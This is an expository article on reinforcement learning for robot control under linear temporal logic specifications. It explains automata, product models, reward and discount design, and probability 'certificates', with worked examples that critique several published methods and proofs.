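# Probability certificates for learned control policies, and best-available policies for specifications that cannot be satisfied

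## The control problem, temporal specifications and what a certificate states

A control policy is a rule by which a machine chooses its next action based on its current state. Engineers can write the rule by hand or have a program find it through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the program acts, collects numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Requirements can be hard to express as rewards. A person can easily understand "Keep visiting the loading bay and the charging point, and never drive into the stairwell", but somebody has to turn it into numbers, and if those numbers are badly chosen, a high score is weak evidence that the robot will do what its owner wanted.

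One line of research therefore writes the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events, and derives the reward from the formula by a fixed procedure. Because the formula has an exact meaning, the probability that the machine will meet it is well defined, and one can try to compute it. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) proposed learning the policy and calculating this probability in parallel, for systems with finitely many states. It calls the probability a "certificate", as does *Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, 2020), a doctoral thesis on the same method. The journal version (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) has the same title as the 2019 preprint but uses a different algorithm, which takes the probability from the learned values instead of calculating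 it in parallel.

### The model and the formula

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent picks an action in each state, and the probability distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A finite MDP consists of finite sets S of states and A of actions, a starting state s₀ and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′). Temporal requirements also need a labelling function L, which gives the basic facts that are true in each state.

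The running example is a robot on a 5×5 grid, which Hasanbeig and colleagues took from an earlier study. Each of the 25 cells is a state. Some cells are labelled A, B or C, but most have no label. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions in which every step has positive probability. Each run produces a sequence of labels (for example, nothing, nothing, A, nothing, B, and so on), and the specification applies only to that sequence.

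A policy gives the action, or a distribution over actions, for each state. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left to make. The probability that a run behaves in a given way then has a definite value.

The robot must visit A and B again and again and never enter C. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for requirements on infinite sequences, this becomes

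□◇A ∧ □◇B ∧ □¬C

The box □ means "always", the diamond ◇ "eventually", ¬ "not" and ∧ "and", so the whole formula means "always eventually A, and always eventually B, and always not C". ◇A is true at a given moment if the robot is in A then or will be after finitely many steps. □◇A requires this at every moment of the run, so after each visit to A there must be another, which makes infinitely many visits. Reversing the two symbols changes the meaning. ◇□A means that at some point the robot enters A and stays there forever, so it could never return to B. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in the survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, call the pattern □◇ recurrence, ◇□ persistence, and □¬C safety.

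Both ◇ and □ are shorthand defined from the basic operator "until". The formula φ₁ U φ₂ holds if φ₂ becomes true at some moment and φ₁ is true at every moment before it. ◇φ means "true U φ", and □φ means ¬◇¬φ, that is, φ never fails. LTL also has a "next" operator, ○, which refers to the following step and is not used in the example.

A finite test record can refute the safety requirement, since one step into C violates the formula permanently, but it cannot refute □◇A, since the robot might still visit A later. No finite record can establish the formula, because a robot that has visited A and B a million times may still get stuck on the next lap. A claim about the whole infinite run therefore cannot rest on test logs alone and requires an argument about how the system is built.

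The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that a run under it meets the formula. The maximum satisfaction probability is the highest that any policy can attain. In the 2019 preprint, Hasanbeig and colleagues call a policy "satisfying" if its satisfaction probability is above zero. Under this definition, a theorem that guarantees a satisfying policy could still allow one that drives into C in 99 runs out of 100.

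### Checking a run with an automaton

Comparing a formula directly with an endless run is impractical, so the standard method uses an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the labels one at a time and changes state in response. A limit-deterministic generalised Büchi automaton (LDGBA) has one or more accepting sets of states, and it accepts a run if the run visits every accepting set infinitely often.

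For the running example, Hasanbeig and colleagues use a machine with three states: "waiting for B", "B seen, waiting for A" and "both seen". After "both seen", a new round begins. A run meets □◇A ∧ □◇B exactly when it passes through "both seen" infinitely often. Fixing the order excludes no run that meets this formula, because a robot that visits both regions infinitely often will always reach B again and then A again. If the robot enters C, the machine has no transition to take and rejects the run. It is convenient to add a violation sink for this case, which is a state that the machine can never leave and from which it cannot accept the run.

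This machine is deterministic: in each state, each label leads to exactly one next state. *Linear-Time Model Checking Branching Processes* (2021) notes that some formulas have no deterministic Büchi automaton, and the usual example is ◇□A. Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton, but its acceptance condition also lists states that the run may visit only finitely often, and its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For the fragment of LTL in which no "until" occurs inside an "always", there is an LDGBA of singly exponential size. Over all of LTL, the worst-case size of an LDGBA is also doubly exponential. For the running example, the Rabin automaton has six states and the LDGBA has three.

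An LDGBA does not need to be fully deterministic because its states are split into two parts, an initial part and an accepting part. The accepting part is deterministic, contains all the accepting sets, and has no transitions back to the initial part. The automaton starts in the initial part and moves to the accepting part by an ε-transition, which reads no label. For ◇□A, taking this transition amounts to guessing that the robot is now in A for good. If the robot then leaves A, even for one step, the run can no longer be accepted.

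### The automaton state as memory

A deterministic policy that depends only on the robot's position may be unable to meet the specification. Suppose a corridor has three cells, with A at the left end and B at the right. The robot must sometimes go left from the middle cell and sometimes right, but a policy with one fixed action per cell always sends it the same way. Randomized policies avoid this problem, since choosing the direction by coin toss would visit both ends infinitely often with probability 1. A deterministic policy can also succeed if it depends on the automaton state as well as the position. In the middle cell, it sends the robot right when the state shows that B must be visited next, and left when it shows that A must be.

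This works only if the automaton state holds the needed memory, and not every correct automaton's state does. In *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020) treat the same formula with an automaton that has one live state and one sink. It has two accepting sets, the transitions that read A and the transitions that read B. The automaton accepts exactly the right runs, but it is in the same state whether the robot has just come from A or from B, so the corridor problem returns. To fix this, Oura and colleagues add a memory vector with one bit per accepting set. Each bit switches to 1 when the run visits its set, and all bits reset to zero once every set has been visited. They prove that the enlarged automaton accepts the same runs as before. In *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Motion Planning with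 Temporal Logic* (2021), a third component of the state, the list of accepting sets not yet visited, serves the same purpose.

In the 2023 article, Hasanbeig and colleagues state as a proposition that the accepting sets still to be visited depend only on the current automaton state. Their argument relies on the particular translation they use, and the proposition holds for their three-state machine but not for LDGBAs in general. In the small machine of Oura and colleagues, a visit to A changes which sets are still to be visited but leaves the automaton state the same. Anyone who uses a different translation tool has to check that the proposition holds or explicitly add memory of the remaining sets.

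### The product model

The product model is the MDP whose states are pairs (s, q) of a system state and an automaton state. Its transition probabilities are

P((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if the automaton moves from q to q′ on reading L(s′), and 0 otherwise.

All the randomness comes from the robot's motion, and the automaton updates deterministically. Pairing the 25 grid cells with the states of the three-state machine gives 75 pairs, whereas the Rabin automaton gives 150. An accepting set of the automaton becomes the set of all pairs whose automaton state belongs to it. A policy that depends only on the current pair is a finite-memory policy for the robot, and the requirement on whole histories becomes a requirement on which pairs recur. A learning program can avoid building this model by storing the current automaton state and updating it with each new label.

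The product represents jumps as extra actions. For every automaton state q that an ε-transition can reach, it has an action ε_q, which leaves the robot where it is and moves the automaton to q with probability 1. The agent therefore chooses when to jump, as it chooses its other actions.

When the agent chooses the automaton's jumps, its chance of success can be lower than the true satisfaction probability. An automaton accepts a run if *some* sequence of jumps would have worked, but the agent has to jump before it sees what happens next. Suppose a badly designed automaton has one jump for heads and one for tails, and accepts if the jump taken matches the next coin toss. Every run has a matching jump, so the automaton accepts all runs and the true satisfaction probability is 1, but an agent that has to choose before the toss succeeds with probability 1/2. An automaton is called "good for MDPs"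 when this loss cannot occur. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) describes learning with such automata, where the agent's options include special "jump" actions. Hasanbeig and colleagues also warn that some published constructions of limit-deterministic automata are unfit for calculating probabilities. A certificate computed on the product therefore depends on the automaton being good for MDPs, however well the agent has learned.

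### Computing the probability when the model is known

If the engineer knows every transition probability, the calculation has two stages. Hasanbeig and colleagues review both in the preprint before they turn to the case where the probabilities are unknown.

The engineer first looks for the accepting end components. An end component is a set of product states with at least one permitted action in each state. No permitted action can lead outside the set, and the permitted actions connect every state in the set to every other. An agent that takes only these actions stays inside forever, and if it keeps using all of them, it visits every state in the set infinitely often with probability 1. The component is accepting if it contains at least one state from each accepting set. On a slippery grid, a cell beside C belongs to such a component only if the robot has an action there with no risk of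 sliding into C.

An agent inside an accepting end component can meet the specification with probability 1. Conversely, under any policy in a finite MDP, the states and actions that recur forever form an end component with probability 1, and the run fails if that component is not accepting. The maximum satisfaction probability therefore equals the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component.

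To find it, let p(s) be the greatest probability of arrival from product state s. It is 1 inside the accepting components and 0 in states from which no path leads to one. Everywhere else

p(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) p(s′).

A small case shows the equation at work. The agent is in a state with two actions. "Short" reaches an accepting component with probability 0.7 and a violation sink with probability 0.3. "Long" stays put with probability 0.5, succeeds with 0.45 and fails with 0.05. On a single attempt "long" looks much worse, 0.45 against 0.7. But staying put costs nothing, since the specification sets no deadline, and the agent may try again. Repeating "long" succeeds with probability

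0.45 + 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.45 + … = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9,

and fails with probability 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. Mixed strategies fall in between. One attempt at "long" followed by "short" gives 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8, two attempts followed by "short" give 0.85, and so on towards 0.9 without passing it. The maximum is 0.9.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues present the same calculation as a linear programme, an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints. It minimises p at the starting state, subject to p(s) being at least Σ P(s, a, s′) p(s′) for every action. The minimisation yields a maximum because any numbers that meet all the constraints are upper bounds on what every policy can achieve, and the smallest such bound is the true maximum. In the small case the constraints are p ≥ 0.7 and p ≥ 0.45 + 0.5p, and the second simplifies to p ≥ 0.9.

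The minimisation also rules out incorrect solutions. Suppose the agent has a third action, "wait", which leaves it where it is with probability 1. Then p = 1 also solves the equation above, because "wait" contributes the term p on the right-hand side and p = p holds for any number. The smallest solution is still 0.9, which is correct because waiting forever achieves nothing.

If no accepting end component is reachable, the maximum satisfaction probability is zero and the specification is infeasible in that model. It may be feasible in another model, unless the formula is contradictory and so no run can satisfy it. Solving the programme is routine once the product has been built, and the heavy computation comes from long formulas. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) reports that LTL model checking on MDPs is complete for doubly exponential time in the worst case.

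### What the word "certificate" covers

Researchers use the word "certificate" for claims of quite different strength. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use it for the result of the linear programme, which is a proof from a known model. Given the stated transition probabilities, the maximum probability in the small case is exactly 0.9, with no data or confidence level involved. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues state explicitly that such guarantees apply to the model and not to the actual system. If the real "long" action succeeds with probability 0.40 and fails with probability 0.10, the true maximum is 0.8, even though 0.9 was correctly derived from the model.

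In the 2019 preprint by Hasanbeig and colleagues, the certificate is a number that the program computes from experience. The program counts how often each action led to each state and uses the observed frequencies in place of the unknown probabilities. The number is guaranteed to converge to the true maximum as experience grows without limit, provided that the program keeps updating every state. In the small case the estimate tends to 0.9, but after 200 attempts it might be 0.97 or 0.8, and the convergence result does not bound the error at that or any other stopping time. The main theorem of the 2023 article also concerns a limit, and it adds a condition on the discount factor, the number below 1 by which the learner shrinks later rewards. Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that, for some discount factor close enough to 1, the policy that maximises reward also maximises the satisfaction probability,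 but the theorem does not specify how close to 1 it must be.

A finite-sample guarantee is a bound that holds with stated confidence after a stated amount of data. Suppose an engineer runs the fixed policy "always long" 1,000 independent times, and 900 runs reach the accepting component. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent trials, then gives a success probability of at least 0.86 with 95% confidence. This confidence level means that the procedure yields a false bound at most one time in twenty. The bound is lower than the observed 0.9, but it is usable as soon as the runs finish. The engineer must be able to recognise an accepting component on arrival, which requires some knowledge of the model.

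Each of these claims can concern either the best possible policy or the learned policy, and confusing the two is an easy and serious mistake. The calculation in the 2019 preprint takes the maximum over actions in every state, so its result describes the best possible policy. If training stops early, while the learner still prefers "short", the estimate of the maximum may already be 0.9, but the robot will succeed with probability 0.7. To certify the learned policy, one has to fix its actions, drop the maximisation and solve the equations for the Markov chain that remains. An operator deciding whether to switch the robot on needs a lower bound on the success probability of the policy it will run, and the maximum is only an upper bound on that probability.

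## Turning the specification into a reward and learning a policy

A program that does not know the transition probabilities cannot compute the accepting end components and steer the robot towards them. It observes only where the robot is and which labels hold there, and it uses the labels to track the automaton's state. Logically-constrained reinforcement learning (LCRL), the method of Hasanbeig and colleagues, uses only this information. It rewards the robot for each visit to an accepting set that is still due, and a standard learning algorithm learns a policy from these rewards.

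### The learning loop

For finite models, that algorithm is Q-learning. The program keeps a table of values Q(s, a), one for each product state s and action a. Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward if the robot takes a in s and acts optimally afterwards. The program also stores the current automaton state and a list of the accepting sets still to be visited, called the accepting frontier. An episode begins with the robot in its starting cell, the automaton in its initial state and every accepting set on the list. Each step then goes as follows.

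1. The program picks the action with the highest Q-value or, now and then, a random one, so that it keeps trying alternatives.
2. The robot moves, and the automaton reads the label of the new cell and changes state.
3. If the new automaton state belongs to a set on the list, the robot earns a fixed reward r_p > 0. Otherwise it earns 0.
4. The program strikes the visited set off the list. If that was the last one, the program refills the list with all the accepting sets except the one just visited.
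5. The program moves the old estimate part of the way towards a new target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − μ) Q(s, a) + μ [R + γ(s) max Q(s′, a′)]

Here R is the reward just earned, s′ is the new product state, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, γ(s) is the discount, and the learning rate μ sets the size of the correction. The episode ends when the automaton enters a violation sink or the steps run out, and the robot then returns to the start. Without restarts, a robot that entered C would spend the rest of its training unable to satisfy the specification.

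Two of the published descriptions contain errors that would affect an implementation. In the 2019 preprint, Hasanbeig and colleagues refill the list with every set except the one just visited. If the automaton has only one accepting set, the list is empty after the first visit, and the robot never receives a reward again. The 2023 definition adds a condition that keeps the set on the list when it is the only one. However, the 2023 pseudocode initializes the list and the step counter only once, before the first episode, although both must be reset at every restart.

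The list is easiest to follow on the small automaton of Oura and colleagues, which has one live state and separate accepting sets for A and B. The table shows seven steps of a robot's walk. Its last two columns show the three-state automaton, whose only accepting set is "both seen", on the same walk.

| Step | Label | Due before | Reward | Due after | Three-state automaton | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
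| 1 | A | A, B | r_p | B | waiting for B | 0 |
| 2 | none | B | 0 | B | waiting for B | 0 |
| 3 | A | B | 0 | B | waiting for B | 0 |
| 4 | B | B | r_p | A | B seen, waiting for A | 0 |
| 5 | none | A | 0 | A | B seen, waiting for A | 0 |
| 6 | B | A | 0 | A | B seen, waiting for A | 0 |
| 7 | A | A | r_p | B | both seen | r_p |

At step 3 the robot earns nothing for returning to A, because only B still needs a visit. On this walk the small automaton gives three rewards and the three-state automaton gives one, because the three-state automaton fixes the order of the visits. Oura and colleagues point out that a fixed order makes rewards sparser. In their experiments, a learner with a single accepting set also found a good policy, but it took longer than one rewarded for visits in either order.

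### What a run earns

An ordinary discount factor shrinks rewards at every step, so it favours a policy that reaches the accepting component early over one that reaches it reliably. In the earlier example, "short" succeeds with probability 0.7 and "long" succeeds with probability 0.9 when repeated. With a discount γ per step, "short" is worth 0.7γ and "long" is worth 0.45γ / (1 − 0.5γ), in units of the value of the accepting component. The learner would choose "short" for any γ below 5/7.

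Hasanbeig and colleagues suggest discounting only at rewarded steps. The factor γ(s) is a constant η, somewhere between 0 and 1, at a step that earns r_p, and it is 1 at every other step. Delay then costs nothing. The first reward counts in full, the second counts η times as much, the third η² times, and a run that earns J rewards in all returns

r_p (1 + η + … + η^(J−1)) = r_p (1 − η^J) / (1 − η).

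A satisfying run earns rewards forever, and its return is r_p / (1 − η). In a finite model, a failing run earns only finitely many rewards with probability 1, because the list eventually contains a set that the run will never visit again, and after that the list cannot refill. Without the list, a robot that circled A and never went to B would keep earning rewards as if it satisfied the specification.

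Multiplying every return by (1 − η) / r_p puts them on a convenient scale. A satisfying run scores 1 and a failing run 1 − η^J. A policy with satisfaction probability p therefore has the scaled return

p + (the average over all runs of 1 − η^J for failing runs and 0 for satisfying ones).

The second term gives some reward even when the policy fails. It shrinks to zero as η approaches 1, leaving only p, so the learned values also contain an estimate of this probability.

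This formula implies the main theorem of the 2023 article, that for some η close enough to 1 the policy that maximises the return also maximises the satisfaction probability. The proof is by contradiction. If the return-maximising policy had a lower satisfaction probability than some other policy, the other policy would have the higher return once η was close enough to 1, because the ratio of their returns tends to the ratio of their probabilities as η tends to 1. One threshold for η works for every pair of policies because a finite product model has only finitely many deterministic policies.

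In the 2019 preprint, Hasanbeig and colleagues made a weaker argument. They assumed a "properly tuned" discount, observed that the expected return is then bounded, and concluded that it is proportional to the satisfaction probability. This does not follow, because proportionality requires the ratio of return to probability to be the same for every policy, and it is not if some policies collect more reward than others on runs that fail the specification.

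### How close to 1 is close enough

Suppose the robot has two ways out of its starting cell. Policy P takes the first, reaches a safe circuit with probability 0.60, and otherwise gets stuck at once without a reward. Policy Q takes the second. It reaches a safe circuit with probability 0.55, and otherwise enters a passage where it earns 10 rewards before it gets stuck. P is the better policy, and its scaled return is 0.60 whatever the value of η. For Q the scaled return is

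0.55 + 0.45 (1 − η^10),

which is 0.843 at η = 0.9 and 0.593 at η = 0.99. With the first setting a perfect learner picks the wrong policy, and no amount of further training will correct it.

The two returns are equal at η ≈ 0.988. If Q's failing runs earned 100 rewards instead of 10, this threshold would rise to about 0.9988. With the original 10 rewards, but a satisfaction probability of only 0.56 for P, it would be about 0.9978. The safe setting depends on how much failing runs can earn and how narrowly the best policy beats the others, and both follow from transition probabilities that the learner does not know. An engineer can check a setting by raising η and training again. If both training runs have converged and the better policy appears only at the higher setting, the first setting was too low. If the policy does not change, the threshold may be higher than both settings.

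If some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1, its scaled return is 1, and every policy that can fail scores less than 1 at any η between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic, no threshold on η is then needed. A learner with noisy estimates may still struggle, since at η = 0.95 a run that fails after 100 rewards scores 0.994. Hasanbeig and colleagues use η = 0.95 or 0.99 in their tabular runs. They list an exact maximum probability for 20 benchmarks, and in 14 of these it is 1, so those 14 hardly test the difficult condition in the theorem.

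Leaving the other steps undiscounted also causes a problem. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues warn in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learning without a discount can settle on wrong values, because the equations it solves have several solutions, as the "wait" action showed. Suppose a run of luck pushes the estimate for "long" above its true value of 0.9, and an update based on it sets the estimate for "wait" to 0.94. Further experience brings "long" back down, but only to 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.92, since the agent expects to get 0.94 after staying put. Trying "wait" again leaves its estimate at 0.94, because the update uses that same estimate as its target. The learner now prefers to wait forever. Starting the table at zero makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The optimality theorem is about the policy with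 the highest true return and doesn't guarantee that Q-learning finds it.

### When the list needs its own memory

The theorem also treats the reward as a function of the product state and the action, but the reward depends on the list, which is not part of the product state. The proof therefore relies on the claim, made by Hasanbeig and colleagues in the proposition discussed earlier, that the automaton state determines what is on the list.

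Their argument relies on how they build the automaton. Its accepting part combines smaller automata, one for each subformula that begins with "always", ordered so that nested subformulas come before those that contain them. They argue that if the automaton returned to the same state with a different list, some set later in the order must have dropped off, which would make its subformula part of an earlier one and contradict the ordering. But a set drops off whenever the run visits it, whether or not its subformula is nested in another. In □◇A ∧ □◇B, for example, neither subformula contains the other. Suppose one small automaton records whether the robot has just read A and the other whether it has just read B. In the middle of a corridor between A and B, both record "no" whichever end the robot came from, so the automaton is in the same state even though B is due in one case and A in the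 other.

Oura and colleagues tested this case with a robot in an environment of eight rooms joined by a corridor. The robot must keep entering one room for A and another for B, and it must never enter four of the others. From the corridor, it enters the room it aims for with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays in the corridor. The policy learned with the frontier reward fails the specification because it always heads for the same room from the corridor. Oura and colleagues got the same result using accepting sets of states instead of transitions, so that choice does not cause the failure.

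Adding their memory vector to the automaton solves the problem but increases the number of states. With f accepting sets there can be 2^f − 1 different memories, which is 3 for the running example and 1,023 for ten sets. Their theorem is weaker than the one in the 2023 article. It guarantees that if some policy satisfies the specification with positive probability, the learned policy also does so for a discount factor close enough to 1. They leave maximising the probability to future work. The two ideas can be combined, though. Once the memory vector is part of the state, the reward depends only on state and action, and the 2023 argument about returns holds without the doubtful proposition.

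### Rabin automata and the grid comparison

Sadigh and colleagues began this line of work in 2014 with deterministic Rabin automata. A Rabin condition consists of pairs of sets. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits one set infinitely often and the other only finitely often. According to Bozkurt and colleagues, the method assigns a negative reward to the set that the run must eventually avoid and a positive reward to the other.

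Hahn and colleagues later found a flaw in this scheme. According to Bozkurt and colleagues, if the automaton has several pairs, or if the model has end components that are not accepting, the reward-maximising policy may not satisfy the specification with probability 1 even though some policy does. For example, with several pairs, suppose a coin toss sends the robot into one of two rooms, and it can meet the first pair only in the first room and the second pair only in the second. The robot can always succeed by meeting the pair available in its room, but if the reward comes from only one pair, the robot has no guidance in half of its runs.

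The running example comes from the 2014 paper, and Hasanbeig and colleagues used it to compare the two methods. They report that LCRL, with a product of 75 states instead of 150, produced the same trajectories after 50 iterations as the older method did after 600. This explains why later work moved to limit-deterministic automata, but the factor of twelve does not measure the benefit of the smaller automaton, because the reward and the learning algorithm also changed. In a fairer comparison from the same article's table of results, LCRL learned this task with each type of automaton and converged after 500 episodes with the limit-deterministic one and 1,000 with the Rabin one. Across the other benchmarks where both versions finished, the Rabin version needed about 1.7 to 5 times as many episodes, and on five benchmarks it ran out of time.

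### Constructions with a single accepting set

A limit-deterministic automaton with only one accepting set needs no list, and so no memory to store one. Hahn and colleagues used such an automaton in 2019. Each visit to an accepting state has a small probability of sending the run to a terminal state, where it receives the reward. If the run continues with probability ζ at each visit, it has reached the terminal state after J visits with probability 1 − ζ^J. This is the scaled return of LCRL with ζ in place of η, so failing runs receive the same partial reward.

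*Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) describes this construction as a translation to average reward. If the terminal state gives a reward of 1 at every step, the long-run average is 1 for a run that reaches it and 0 for any other, so the expected average equals the probability of reaching it. Rewarding accepting visits directly would not work, because the average would depend on how often they happen. A policy that succeeds half the time and then visits an accepting state every second step would average 0.25, more than the 0.1 of a policy that always succeeds but takes ten steps per visit.

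Hahn and colleagues also gave a counterexample to the early form of LCRL. Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, replied that the critics had overlooked that the algorithm works in episodes and allows a discount factor of 1. A discount factor of 1 removes the bias towards early rewards, but a higher return still need not mean a higher probability of satisfying the specification. In an episode of fixed length, the undiscounted return counts rewards, so a policy that succeeds half the time with a reward every 10 steps has a higher expected return than one that always succeeds with a reward every 30. The later rule, which discounts by η only at rewarded steps, avoids this particular fault because all satisfying runs have the same return.

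Bozkurt and colleagues use two discount factors. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts later rewards by γ_B, while every other state gives no reward and discounts by γ. Both factors are below 1, so Q-learning converges to a unique solution and the "wait" problem disappears. They prove that the value of every policy, not only the best one, tends to its satisfaction probability as γ tends to 1, provided that 1 − γ shrinks much faster than 1 − γ_B. In their experiments, γ_B is 0.99 and γ is 0.99999. In one experiment, the specification requires a robot to check on a baby repeatedly, return to its charger, fetch an adult if the baby wakes, and stay out of a danger zone. The automaton has 47 states and the product model has 940.

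With γ below 1, delay again matters slightly. At these settings, a policy that is certain to satisfy the specification but takes 100 ordinary steps between accepting states has a value of 0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99999^100) ≈ 0.91 when it is in an accepting state. With 10 steps in between, the value would be 0.99. A policy with only a 0.93 chance of reaching the 10-step cycle, and no reward if it fails, could therefore score about 0.92, which is higher than the score of a policy that always reaches the 100-step cycle. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that this cannot happen once γ exceeds some threshold. Their proof requires each policy's value to differ from its satisfaction probability by less than half the smallest gap between any two policies' satisfaction probabilities. For P and Q, if delay is ignored, this requires a discount factor of about 0.9943 at rewarded steps, although 0.988 would be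 enough. The smallest gap again depends on the unknown model.

Shao and Kwiatkowska set out to replace such existence claims with settings that an engineer can calculate. Their program counts accepting visits and lets the reward grow with the count up to a cap U, so that a run which soon fails collects little. A rewarded step discounts the future by one minus the reward, and other steps discount it by γ. They state that the following choice is sufficient:

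U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C × N + D)

C is the expected number of accepting states that a run visits before it gets stuck in a failing component, D is the expected number of other states it visits before it enters an accepting component, and N is the expected number of steps between accepting visits after that. According to the paper, an engineer who knows only the number of states and the smallest transition probability p_min can replace C and D with the number of states divided by p_min, and N with the number of states.

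The example of P and Q shows that this recipe is not safe in general. Q's failing runs visit 10 accepting states, so under the recipe the reward can be a constant 0.1 and the discount at rewarded steps can be 0.9. At that setting Q scores 0.843 and P scores 0.60. Letting the reward rise in equal increments to the same cap over ten visits, as Shao and Kwiatkowska do in their experiments, lowers Q's score to about 0.72, which is still too high. The example needs 13 states and has a smallest probability of 0.4, so the cruder bounds give C = 32.5 and a score for Q of about 0.67, which is also too high. The recipe does not account for the gap between the policies' satisfaction probabilities, and no setting chosen without it can be sufficient for every model. Their theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that suitable values of U and γ exist.

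The experiments are better evidence for the method than the recipe is. Shao and Kwiatkowska passed each learned policy to PRISM, a program that computes satisfaction probabilities exactly from a known model, and averaged the results over 100 training runs. One test was designed to mislead the learner. An easy route leads past several accepting states into a dead end, while the right route goes through a gate that opens only by chance. The route to the dead end rewards failure, just as policy Q's passage does. Their method learned the right policy, the methods of Hahn and of Bozkurt learned it more slowly, and the frontier method of Hasanbeig and colleagues did not converge. On a slippery 8×8 grid, their learner converged after about 150,000 steps, while the three older methods had barely begun to improve after 1.2 million. Much of that speed came from a separate technique. After each real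 move, the program also works out what would have happened in every other automaton state and updates those table entries too.

They also varied the settings on the trap. The learner failed to find the best policy with U = 0.5 or γ = 0.9, while the more cautious U = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 did no harm compared with their defaults of 0.1 and 0.99. This was only one small model, and erring towards 1 has not become a general rule. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same method, Shao (2025) still describes existing algorithms with optimality guarantees as impractical, because they need too much experience and it is unclear how to choose the settings on which the guarantee depends.

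## Estimating the satisfaction probability during learning

Even with a well-chosen discount factor, training produces a policy and a table of values, neither of which directly shows how often the robot will succeed. Hasanbeig and colleagues have published two ways to estimate this, one from transition counts in the 2019 preprint and one from the learned values in the 2023 article. The two estimates rest on different assumptions and go wrong in different ways, so interpreting a probability attached to an LCRL policy requires knowing which method produced it.

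### Counting transitions

The counting estimate needs some tables beside the Q-table. Ψ(s, a) counts how often the robot has taken action a in state s, and ψ(s, a, s′) counts how often this led to s′. The ratio ψ/Ψ, written P̄(s, a, s′), replaces the unknown transition probability. Another table holds the current estimate p(s) for each product state. It starts at 0 in violation sinks and at 1 everywhere else. After each move, the program updates the state that the robot has just left:

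p(s) ← max over actions a of Σ P̄(s, a, s′) p(s′)

All other entries keep their values until the robot visits them. The earlier choice between "short" and "long" illustrates the updates, with the true probabilities in place of the frequencies. The estimate starts at 1, the first update gives 0.45 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95, and the next two give 0.925 and 0.9125. The estimates converge to the correct answer, 0.9.

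If every entry starts at 1, the program doesn't have to find the accepting end components. A robot inside one can stay there forever, so the component's entries remain at 1. If every entry started at 0, none could rise, because the update only averages values already in the table. Someone would first have to identify the accepting components and set their entries to 1, which requires knowing which transitions are possible.

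The update uses neither the reward nor η, so a badly chosen discount cannot distort the estimate. Exploration also concentrates the updates on states that the robot reaches, whereas standard value iteration updates every state in the model.

The policy is learned without a model, but computing this estimate involves building one. Hasanbeig and colleagues criticise earlier methods for producing policies whose quality depends on estimated transition probabilities. The same criticism applies to their own certificate, but not to their policy, because Q-learning does not use the counters. *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018) had already described the same calculation as an optional component.

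The counters' initial values affect early estimates. Ψ starts at 1 to avoid division by zero, and the program enters the first observed outcome of each action as 2 so that the frequencies add up to 1. The first outcome therefore counts double. For example, if 20 attempts at "long" bring 9 successes, 10 stays and 1 failure, and the failure comes first, the estimate tends to 9/(9 + 2) ≈ 0.82 instead of 0.9. After 2,000 attempts in the same proportions, the extra count hardly matters. An action that the robot has never tried has frequency 0 for every outcome, so it contributes 0 to the maximum. If the robot's only attempt in a state was a failed "short", the estimate for that state is 0. Early estimates can therefore be too low as well as too high, even though the table starts with high values.

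The preprint's text also defines the counters for the robot's own states, but its pseudocode indexes them by product state. Counting by the robot's own states is better, because an action moves the robot in the same way whatever the automaton state. With the three-state automaton, one shared counter can collect up to three times as much data as the fullest of three separate ones.

### A system with one state

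One example is a system with one state, one action, "stay", and the goal ◇t ("eventually t"). The state is not labeled t, so no run can meet the goal and the true probability is 0. The automaton waits in its first state until it reads t, then moves to an accepting state and remains there. It has no violation sink because it is built from the formula alone, which allows t to follow any finite wait, even though t can never occur in this system.

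The estimate for the product state therefore starts at 1. When the robot stays, the program records that "stay" leads back to the same state with frequency 1, so the update becomes p ← 1 × p. The estimate remains 1 no matter how many steps the robot takes. More data cannot help, since the recorded frequency was exactly right from the first step.

This example takes a violation sink to be a component that the automaton cannot leave, as in the preprint's text. The formal definition omits that condition and requires only a strongly connected set of automaton states that misses at least one accepting set and is not part of a larger connected set. Under the definition alone, the waiting state for ◇t would be a sink, since it loops back to itself and is not accepting. The estimate would then be 0 for every system, including one where t is a single step away, and each training episode would end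 before the first move. The 2023 article repeats the definition, but the reading in the preprint's text must be the intended one.

Hasanbeig and colleagues state as a proposition that the equation behind the update has only one solution, but in the one-state system the equation is p = p, and every number from 0 to 1 is a solution. They also cite a lemma that they call a contraction property, but it guarantees only that an update never increases the largest difference between two tables of estimates. In the one-state system, the gap between the estimate and the true probability stays at 1 after every update, which is consistent with the lemma. A contraction in the usual sense would shrink the difference by a fixed factor below 1 with each update, which would guarantee a unique solution. A discount would provide that factor, but the result would no longer be the satisfaction probability.

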